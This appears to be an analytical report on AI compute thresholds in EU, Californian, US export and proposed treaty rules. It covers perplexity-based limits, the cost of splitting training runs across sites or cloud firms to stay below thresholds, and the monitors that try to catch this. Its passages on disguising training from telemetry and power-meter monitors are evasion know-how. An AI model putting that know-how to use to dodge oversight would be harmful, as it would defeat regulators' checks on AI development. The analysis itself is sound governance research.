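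The industry submission proposed leaving the compute used to generate synthetic data out of the count. It argued that this compute has no direct connection to the data developers finally use, since they rarely use a whole synthetic dataset. It also argued that working out how much compute went into the part they kept is technically infeasible.

The Commission's count includes discarded outputs, so that second calculation is unnecessary. But developers can leave out failed experiments in generating data, while they must include the rejected outputs from a successful one, and it won't always be obvious which outputs belong to which. A developer that buys text from another company's model may also not know how many parameters that model has.

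Still, leaving out synthetic data altogether would make the count much less informative. In the second version of the example, the count would fall from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, even though choosing the best tenth of the text presumably made the small model good.

### Computing after training, and several models together

A count of training compute also leaves out the computing done when people use the model. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10^13 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering a hard question, it needs 100 times as many operations. The longer attempt may well produce a better answer, but the model's training compute stays the same. The extra computing enters the EU's count only if the developer later trains a model on the results.

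Ten models working together, each trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, add up to twice the threshold in California's SB 53, but none of them is a frontier model. The law does address combinations in its definition of catastrophic risk, which can include harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model materially contributed to the harm. A large developer that studies such risks therefore has a reason to consider what its model could do alongside other tools. But the law requires this only when at least one model has passed the threshold.

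### How thresholds wear out

Even a perfect count of training compute becomes less useful as AI gets more efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

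Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of this. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler assumed, chips lower costs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The rest must come from other causes, such as smaller models that match larger ones, better software and lower profit margins. Epoch's figures are for the cost of using models, so they don't prove that the training compute behind a given ability fell as quickly. But they make it likely that models below a fixed threshold can now do things that once required a model above it.

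More models are crossing the EU's 10^25 threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The industry submission asked for 10^26. The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), but by April it had not committed to a change.

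A higher threshold would spare developers whose models are no longer among the best, but it would also exempt more models that can do what the best ones did two years ago. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects the threshold to rise as models improve. That makes sense if the rule is meant to find new and unfamiliar risks, but less sense if it is meant to prevent misuse, because a model that can help someone commit a serious crime can still do so after a better model comes out.

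### Limiting models by perplexity

One response is to measure what training produced instead of how much computing it used. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

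Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Then:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 every time, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction.

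Measuring a model's perplexity, a score of how well it predicts text, would avoid several of the problems above. A tester could measure firm B's finished model without asking who did which part of the training. Distillation and more efficient training would affect the score to the extent that they improved the model's predictions. However, a company can calculate training compute in advance, but it can only forecast perplexity until it has a model to test. Companies would also have to agree on which text to use, since the same model gets different scores on news articles and computer code.

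Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company close to the limit could keep improving its models while their perplexity hardly changed.

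Kaplan's objection is serious because reinforcement learning is already a standard part of training, and California's law names it. A compute count would at least include that training. Altman and Brockman's yardstick would reflect a better training method that needs no extra computing, which a compute count misses. Both measures still score each model separately, so two models that are each below the limit would also pass when someone uses them together.

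## What it costs to split a training run, and whether it can be detected

Current AI laws rely on developers to report their own training compute and give regulators no way to check the figures, as the forum post *flop around and find out llm training workload size* points out. A developer willing to break the law could therefore report a false number without splitting the run. Splitting becomes useful when someone else is watching, such as a cloud company that reports large jobs or an inspector who looks for large clusters. Its value to the developer then depends on how much worse or more expensive it makes the model, and on whether the watcher can still tell that the parts belong to one run.

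### Why training usually happens in one place

Thousands of chips train a large model at once. Each chip processes its share of a batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results so they all continue from the same updated model. They may do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, so companies put the chips close together and connect them with very fast cables.

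Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen over home internet connections. The example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, whose training took about 235,000 updates. For each update, a site would have to send and receive a 32-bit number for every parameter:

2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 bits ≈ 4.3 × 10^13 bits

Uploading that takes about 8 days at 60 million bits a second, a typical home upload speed. Uploading all the updates would take about 5,000 years.

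Researchers have reduced this by letting the sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. In the DeepSeek example, that would cut the 5,000 years to about 10. The sites can also send less data each time, for instance by rounding the numbers. Rounding from 32 bits to 4 would cut the time further, to about 16 months.

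However, the copies drift apart while they train on different text, so their average is not as good as one model that learned from all of it. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight hurt the model as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much compute as training at one.

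Splitting a run is much easier for a company with two large data centres. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two sites about 1,000 km apart and kept more than 96% of the speed it had reached at a single site. So a company that splits a run for lawful reasons, such as a shortage of electricity, can lose little speed. But each of those sites was far larger than the size at which the strictest proposals would require registration. Somebody trying to avoid notice would need smaller sites, probably with slower connections.

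### The price of staying below every limit

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the riskiest AI development, estimated the cost of splitting a training run. The paper imagines a rich developer who has two years to train a large model without registering any hardware. To avoid registration, the developer can put no more computing power at each site than that of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, the limit in a treaty that MIRI researchers proposed. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, which are thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre.

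Rahman's simulator starts with the operations the chips perform and subtracts the work lost by splitting the run. Infrequent communication wastes 2–10% of the work, and compressing the messages wastes about 1%. Drift between the copies of the model is usually the largest loss, and can waste 10% to 85% depending on the number of sites and the size of the model. If the model is too big for one site, the sites must also pass intermediate results to each other, which wastes more. The simulator calls the remainder "local-equivalent" compute, the amount of work a single cluster would have had to do for the same result.

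The simulator then adjusts separately for model size. Small sites don't have enough memory for a very large model, so the developer trains a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. A developer using one big cluster could get an equally good model with less compute.

| Local-equivalent compute | Rule with this threshold | Estimated hardware cost | Ordinary training that would give an equally good model |
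|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI researchers' proposed treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

These costs include hardware but not buildings or staff. Rahman estimates that at 10^25 FLOP, splitting a run costs about three times as much as training in one place. That would be an unwelcome expense, but a company that badly wanted to avoid the rules might still pay it. Above that level, the cost rises steeply. The $3.8 billion run costs more than 120 times as much as the $31 million one, but the resulting model is equivalent to only about three times as much ordinary training.

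### Why the largest split run produces a much smaller model

In the $3.8 billion run, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. After the losses from splitting, 39% of that work is left, and after the adjustment for the size of the model, 21% of the remainder:

2.54 × 10^26 × 0.393 × 0.212 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

More than nine-tenths of the computing adds nothing that a better-organised run would have needed.

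Thresholds depend on a link between compute and capability, and splitting a run breaks it. California's law counts the operations a developer uses, so it would put the $3.8 billion run at 2.5 × 10^26, well above its threshold. An ordinary run that produced an equally good model would take 2.1 × 10^25 operations and fall below the threshold. A regulator who failed to notice the split run would have missed a model that the state wouldn't have regulated if it had been trained in the usual way. Something similar is true of the $31 million run and the EU's threshold.

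At 10^24 FLOP, by contrast, the split run loses very little. Low thresholds are therefore much easier to evade than high ones, at least for someone who wants a good model rather than just a large number of operations. This is a problem for the proposed treaty, which sets a low limit because its supporters want to stop dangerous models early.

The larger split runs could still be dangerous. Epoch AI's estimate for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, is also 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By the estimate Rahman uses, better training methods cut the compute needed to reach the same result by about two-thirds each year, so a model trained today with the equivalent of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP should be considerably better than GPT-4 was. Rahman also thinks the adjustment for model size is too harsh in moderate cases, because developers often train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run.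 The $3.8 billion run is not a moderate case, though, because it trains its model about 50 times longer than would be efficient.

### How far to trust the estimates

The two-year limit favours the evader. Rahman took it from a formula for the longest training run worth doing:

longest useful run = 1 / (growth in hardware efficiency + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending)

If all three grow quickly, a developer who starts later with better chips and more money will overtake one who is still training. Rahman assumed that a treaty had slowed progress by more than 75%, which gives 740 days. At today's rates, the formula gives about four and a half months. To do two years' work in that time, an evader would need more than five times as much hardware, and the extra sites would worsen the drift.

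Rahman replies that even six months would be enough to pass the relevant thresholds by wide margins. That is plausible for the treaty's 10^24 limit, but it can't be true of the cheapest runs that reach 10^25 or 10^26 in two years, because the same hardware would do only a quarter of the computation in six months.

The simulator also extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind it. Researchers had measured the main losses on models with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and Rahman extends those results to as many as 250 times that number of copies. More cautious assumptions about one of the losses reduce the value of a run with 2,000 sites by 49%. The largest runs would also need tens of trillions of tokens of good, unrepeated text, more than anyone has yet assembled from the open web.

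However, Rahman did not account for improvements in the methods, and a real training run has already done better than some of the simulator's assumptions. The $1.6 million estimate is the most believable of the three because it is close to what people have done. The $3.8 billion estimate is best read as a sign that splitting gets very expensive at that scale.

### The largest runs so far

Independent participants trained Covenant-72B, the run that did better than the simulator assumed, over the internet. It appears to be the largest model anyone has trained this way. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the organisers announced the model in March 2026, after training its 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the treaty's limit, a twentieth of the EU's threshold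 and less than a two-hundredth of California's.

The model scored about as well on a general knowledge test as Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter Import AI (*ImportAI 449*, 2026) that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned now.

*Agora* (2026) describes a harder test, which Pluralis Research ran with a smaller model. Anyone could join, and most of the 330 machines were consumer hardware on internet connections. Machines joined and left throughout the 40 days of training. The run was still 63% as efficient as a central cluster, and the model was almost as good as one that Pluralis trained centrally for comparison. But training its 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens used only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the EU's threshold is nearly 400 times higher.

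Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models at the time. Their compute was growing faster, though, at about 20-fold a year compared with 5-fold for the leading developers. If the 20-fold growth continued from Covenant-72B, a run over the internet would reach the EU's threshold in about spring 2027. Covenant-72B's record may not last, since BlockEden.xyz reported in April that the network behind it was already planning a trillion-parameter model.

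Epoch AI thinks decentralized training could work even at the scale of the best models, but it doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough chips this decade. The largest active network it found would have needed about three and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. Folding@home, the largest collaborative computing effort in history, used computers lent by volunteers for medical research. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

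Volunteer projects are good evidence that the technique works, but little evidence of whether it can be used secretly. They advertise for participants and publish their progress, which an evader would want to avoid.

### Adding up rented computing

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026), Emmanouil Seferis and Tim Fist are much more hopeful about catching evaders. They consider three kinds of compute structuring. A developer can run the parts one after another, with each job continuing from the model the last one produced. It can run them at the same time, under different accounts or at different cloud companies, and have them exchange updates. Or it can disguise training as some other kind of work, such as weather forecasting.

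Their case for detection rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can handle the training of the most advanced models.
2. These companies can record basic facts about each job, such as its size and how much data it exchanges, without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They verify who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to each other or to a regulator.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

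Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies already have most of the records they would need to detect a split training run. The main thing missing is the sharing of reports, which Seferis and Fist consider more a political problem than a technical one.

Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies mark every job that could be training, including doubtful ones, and that the compute in each customer's marked jobs then be added up across companies. If the legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP, they suggest marking jobs from about 10^24. If a developer split a run of 10^26 FLOP into 50 jobs of 2 × 10^24 and placed them with three cloud companies, each job would be marked and the total would reach the threshold.

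The scheme also includes a speed threshold. Seferis and Fist accept that nobody can stop a patient developer from eventually training a large model, but they think making training take three years or more is enough, because the model would be out of date by then. Performing 10^26 operations in three years requires about 10^18 a second. If inspectors looked into every customer whose combined jobs ran faster than that, an evader could avoid inspection only by taking about three years or more.

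Running the parts in sequence doesn't help under this scheme, because the total stays the same. Disguising a job doesn't help much either, according to Seferis and Fist, since a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. Parts that run at the same time must exchange updates, which they do at regular intervals. A job that looks like training doesn't normally need to exchange much data with the outside world, so a cloud company that saw this would have good reason to be suspicious.

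Seferis and Fist admit that their method would fail if developers could train the parts almost independently and join them at the end, because the parts would exchange hardly any data to detect. Researchers have done this with small models, but nobody knows whether it would work for the most advanced ones.

The argument is sensible, but it is untested and relies partly on old evidence. Seferis and Fist doubted that distributed training would scale partly because the experiments they knew of used models with at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has 72 billion. Its participants still exchanged data, so it isn't the case Seferis and Fist feared, but it makes parallel splitting a more realistic threat. Kryś and colleagues draw the same lesson from distributed training methods and conclude that checking customers' identities has become more important.

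The assumption about ten cloud companies is strongest for the largest runs. Many smaller companies could supply the $7 million worth of computing that Heim and Koessler thought enough for 10^25 FLOP. Some of the largest cloud companies also train advanced models, so they would be reporting on themselves, which is hardly better than the self-reporting that laws already rely on.

### Whether a monitor can recognise training

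A cloud company can add up training jobs only if it recognises them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out that Seferis and Fist's argument fails if customers can disguise training as other work. They tested whether software could recognise training from routine chip readings, such as power use and temperature, which reveal nothing about the customer's data. Across about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, their software correctly distinguished training from other work 98.2% of the time.

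The software did worse when the researchers deliberately disguised the training. On the hardest disguises, of kinds it hadn't seen before, its accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%. At the low end, it missed more than half of the training runs. Having many chances to detect a long training run helps a monitor less than it seems to, because a disguise that works on one job may well work on many others.

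The software also wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that weren't training. At a cloud company with 10,000 such jobs, that would mean about 300 false alarms. This is probably acceptable for Seferis and Fist's scheme, because it concerns only very large jobs and few customers run those. A company that tried to monitor every small customer in the same way would waste a lot of time.

If the developer owns the chips, an inspector can't rely on the chips' own readings, because the developer might tamper with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a power meter that sits outside the chips and beyond the developer's control. During training, power use rises and falls in a regular pattern, because chips use more power while they calculate than while they communicate. In simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs when the developer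 didn't try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective one hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter detected at least 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, hiding the rhythm also meant using 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

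These are good results for the inspector, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues generated all their power data with a model, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could trigger a false alarm. The inspector must also know where the site is to attach a meter, and Rahman's hypothetical developer tries to keep the site hidden.

### Rented chips and hidden ones

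The two sides seem to disagree mainly because they assume the developer gets its computing in different ways. In Seferis and Fist's argument, the developer rents it, so every part of the run leaves a record with a company that has no particular wish to hide it. Rahman's developer buys the hardware and spreads it over many small sites, so no cloud company has job records to add up.

The difference also affects how useful internet traffic is for detecting a split run. A cloud company can see that a job looks like training and sends out data at regular intervals. An internet provider sees only encrypted traffic from one building among millions, and Rahman calculates that each site could use less bandwidth than an average American household connection provides. Rahman's conclusion that monitoring the internet would probably not find a split run outside the cloud is therefore compatible with Seferis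 and Fist's view that data exchanges give one away inside it.

A company that trains in its own large data centres has no landlord to keep records, but satellite images and electricity use show where the buildings are, so an outside power meter could be useful there.

In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), Rahman calls it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a split training run secret if governments tracked chips, rewarded whistleblowers and carried out inspections. A split run needs people to install and repair equipment at every site, and any of them might talk. Rahman expects these methods to work less well against a government that is hiding its own project, because foreign authorities would find it harder to reach and protect its employees.

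The runs that are cheapest to split are also the easiest to hide. The hardware for the $3.8 billion run is roughly 0.5% of the world's AI chips, by Epoch AI's count at the end of 2025, and somebody would probably notice purchases on that scale. The $31 million run would need less than 0.01%, and far fewer technicians.

Heim and another researcher, Konstantin Pilz, told Transformer that fears about distributed training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train the most advanced models, even across several locations, so governments would have few companies to watch. That is reassuring about the most advanced models but not about a 10^24 limit, which a developer could exceed with $1.6 million of hardware.

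### Evidence that would settle the question

The cost estimates depend mostly on how far hundreds of copies drift apart. Researchers could measure this by training the same medium-sized model twice, once in a single cluster and once in several hundred copies, and comparing the results. They could simulate slow connections inside one data centre, so they wouldn't need hundreds of real sites. If the drift were much smaller than Rahman assumes, the $3.8 billion figure would fall sharply, and high thresholds would lose much of the protection they now get from the cost of splitting.

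The obvious way to test detection on rented computing is a trial with several real cloud companies. A team with permission could split a harmless training job among them, alongside ordinary customers' work, and the companies could try to find it using their normal records. The trial should report both how often the companies found the job and how many honest customers they wrongly suspected, because both are needed to judge whether this kind of detection is practical.

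Changes in how developers train models could make both results less useful. Reinforcement learning needs fewer updates between chips than pre-training, which makes it easier to spread out. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect, a company that works on distributed training, has used more than 800 machines for reinforcement learning. During much of this training, the model writes answers for the developer to score, and a chip doing this behaves much like one answering customers' questions. A monitor designed to detect the rhythm of pre-training might miss it, so any serious trial should include reinforcement learning too.

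Governments could best detect hidden hardware by comparing the number of advanced chips sold, which chip makers know roughly, with the number in known data centres. If they could account for all but 0.1% of the chips, an evader would struggle to find enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but there would still be more than enough for one of 10^24.

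## Controls on clusters, cloud customers, chips and whole companies

Splitting a training run makes each job smaller but does not reduce the total chips or money the developer needs. Governments could therefore count chips, rented computing or company spending instead of the operations in each run.

| Control | What it adds up | Who has the figures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster register | Chips joined together at one site | The owner | Sites below the limit |
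| Cloud customer checks | Computing that one customer rents | Cloud companies | Developers with their own chips |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Computing that a data centre supplies to Chinese companies | Data centres and chip exporters | Use spread over unconnected data centres |
| Chip register | Chips that each owner holds | The government | Smuggled chips and many older ones |
| Company-wide rules | Spending or revenue of a company and its affiliates | The company and its auditors | Work divided among unrelated firms |

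### Registering clusters

According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the treaty that Aaron Scher and other MIRI researchers proposed in 2025 would require the registration and monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100 chips. Executive Order 14110's reporting limit for clusters was about 6,300 times higher.

Sixteen H100s, with their servers and networking, cost about $800,000 at the prices Rahman uses in that paper. The register would therefore include universities and small companies that have no plans to train an advanced model. Rahman replies that research workstations usually have four to eight chips and that a standard AI server also falls below the limit. But a laboratory with three connected eight-chip servers would have to register, and monitoring is a bigger burden than registering.

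Rahman proposes a second limit, on memory, to make it harder to stay off the register by using many small sites. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so if the treaty limited only speed, an unregistered site could have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. The amendment would require owners to register any cluster that exceeded 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes).

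Rahman estimates that the amendment would cut the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $46 million instead of $31 million, an increase of roughly 50% that a rich company could still afford. The amendment also wouldn't affect the $1.6 million run that reaches the treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP, because its sites are already within the amendment's memory limit.

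The better argument for the amendment is that extra sites need extra staff and give inspectors more places to find. The treaty provides for short-notice inspections, like those the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Evidence from one site could lead inspectors to the others. But with some newer methods, training can continue after a few sites are lost, so Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the whole suspected network.

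### Checking cloud customers

When Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer checks in 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their advanced chips. The checks would apply to customers whose total computing use passed a high threshold. Cloud companies can work out this total from billing records and cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after export.

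In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) added two measures against splitting. Cloud companies would report every six months how much computing they sold to each region, since a sudden rise in small jobs could be a sign of compute structuring. The companies would also compare their lists of customers close to the threshold, using a cryptographic method called private set intersection that lets two companies find the names on both lists without revealing any others.

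If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a customer buys 9 × 10^25 from each of two companies, the comparison would reveal it. If the customer instead buys 2 × 10^25 from each of six companies, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is still above the threshold, but each purchase may be too far below it to put the customer on any company's list. Seferis and Fist's proposal to start marking jobs at about 10^24 FLOP would address this case, but it would require checking more customers.

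Comparing lists also requires companies to know who owns each customer. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American cloud companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners. An owner meant anyone who substantially controlled the customer or held at least 25% of it. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and keep them for at least two years after the account closed.

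The proposal didn't apply if the customer and all its owners were American. It was still a proposal in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders it was meant to carry out. Heim and colleagues had recommended extending the checks to domestic customers, at least for the largest amounts of computing. They also wanted to include AI companies that use their own data centres, so that a developer couldn't avoid the checks by calling its computing internal.

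The main objection is privacy. Heim and Egan reply that cloud companies already record each customer's use for billing, so controls based on those records need not reduce privacy further. This is a good defence of adding up each customer's computing, but a weaker one of the 2024 proposal, which generally required identity checks before a foreign customer could open an account, however much computing the customer wanted.

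A high threshold would remove most of the problem. Heim and colleagues have in mind customers whose computing jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Few private individuals spend that much, and a cloud company would normally want to identify them before giving them credit. For the same reason, Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition among cloud companies.

### Renting American chips abroad

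The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. A Chinese company can't avoid this by buying through a foreign subsidiary, because whether the seller needs a licence depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. The government confirmed this in May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

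The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't an export. Data centres could therefore rent Chinese customers remote use of chips that those customers couldn't buy without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

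One customer was ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that the company had gained access to more than 2,000 of these chips in a Norwegian data centre. The British cloud company Nscale had signed the contract with Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing didn't mention ByteDance directly.

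Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

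"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Even if ByteDance's 2,000 chips were no faster than H100s, they would be far above the limit.

TPP measures speed, so the rule doesn't add up computing over time. If 760 H100s ran for a year at half their top speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, they would perform:

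760 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.5 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A Chinese company could pass the EU's compute threshold in under a year at a data centre within the limit. Reaching 10^26 FLOP there would take more than eight years, so the limit on one data centre is strict for the most advanced models.

The rule is less strict when computing is spread across several data centres. It adds up the computing that a data centre supplies to all its Chinese customers, and counts "linked" data centres together if their networks let them share work and data as a single system. It doesn't appear to add up what one customer rents from unconnected companies. If a customer rents 10 million TPP from each of four companies, it has 40 million, but no data centre has crossed the limit. Regulators could argue that a customer who trains one model across all four data centres has linked them. But exporters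 need a licence only if they know about the prohibited use, and each company may not know about the other three.

Other parts of the rule deal with evasion more thoroughly. They cover later changes of use, so a data centre can't buy chips for European customers and then freely rent them to Chinese ones. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres and exporters must check whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls a customer, even indirectly. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts because the bureau considers them less of a threat. But the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption works only if data centres can tell the two kinds of work apart.

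Heim and Egan argued in 2023 against a general ban on cloud access for Chinese companies, warning that it would push customers towards less regulated countries and encourage China to develop its own technology. The new rule partly answers the first concern because it applies to the chips wherever they are. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements. The second concern remains because the rule doesn't cover chips that China makes without American technology.

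It also burdens firms that have nothing to do with China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, countries that BIS considers more likely than most to let chips reach restricted buyers. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, so a Brazilian start-up may have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in the same city doesn't need.

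Nvidia has reportedly set its own limit, telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it is a poor measure of how much computing Chinese customers receive. A very large cloud company could meet the target and still supply them with more chips than a small competitor owns.

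### Counting chips and tracing purchases

A government could also limit how many chips each buyer receives. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let exporters ship up to 26.9 million TPP a year to any one buyer under a simplified procedure, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. The limit applied to the year's total, so splitting an order into small shipments wouldn't have avoided it. The rule also set totals for whole countries, and guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security explained which licensed chips counted towards them. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally cancelled it.

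The US has used totals for other purposes too. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) required exporters seeking a licence to sell certain chips to China to show that shipments of each product to China and Macau would stay below half of shipments to American customers. This limit helps protect the American supply, but it doesn't restrict how many chips one Chinese buyer can collect.

A full chip register would go further by requiring owners to report when they acquired, transferred or scrapped an advanced chip. The government could then count all of an owner's chips across every site. Rahman considers this especially useful against split training runs, because they need more chips than ordinary runs. The register would hold sensitive commercial information, but it wouldn't need to record what the chips were used for.

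Owners could lie about where their chips are, so researchers have proposed building a location check into the chips. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away, because light travels 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer.

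Today's chips don't have this check, and engineers can't add it to many of them, so a register would rely on owners' reports as long as those chips remained in use. Developers can also combine different kinds of chips in one training run. Rahman warns that an evader could use registered chips for part of the work and older, unregistered ones for the rest.

Purchases should also leave records with banks and chip sellers and in the buyer's own accounts, and investigators already use such records to find people who split bank deposits. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a secret run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $441 million, and thinks a private company in a market economy would find it hard to hide that spending. The $1.6 million needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP is much less conspicuous, because many honest companies spend that much on computers.

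Employees could help investigators find smaller purchases. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman would like to extend these rewards to secret training runs. Such a scheme could start working immediately, unlike new chips.

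### Regulating the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate developers by their annual spending avoids much of this counting. A company's accounts should already include its cloud bills, its chip purchases and the salaries of its researchers. The suggested threshold of $1 billion would exempt nearly all small firms.

California's SB 53 already has a company-wide test, but it uses revenue. A frontier developer counts as large, and has extra duties such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, even through intermediaries. A developer with $50 million in revenue therefore counts as large if it belongs to a group that earned $2 billion.

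This prevents a big company from avoiding the extra duties by moving its AI work to a subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to how much AI development a company does. A new company could raise $5 billion and spend it all on training before it had any customers, and SB 53 would not treat it as large. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. SB 53 also applies the revenue test only to companies that already count as frontier developers, so the test doesn't cover firms A and B, which split one model's training.

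The newest company-wide measures in the United States are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The promises follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

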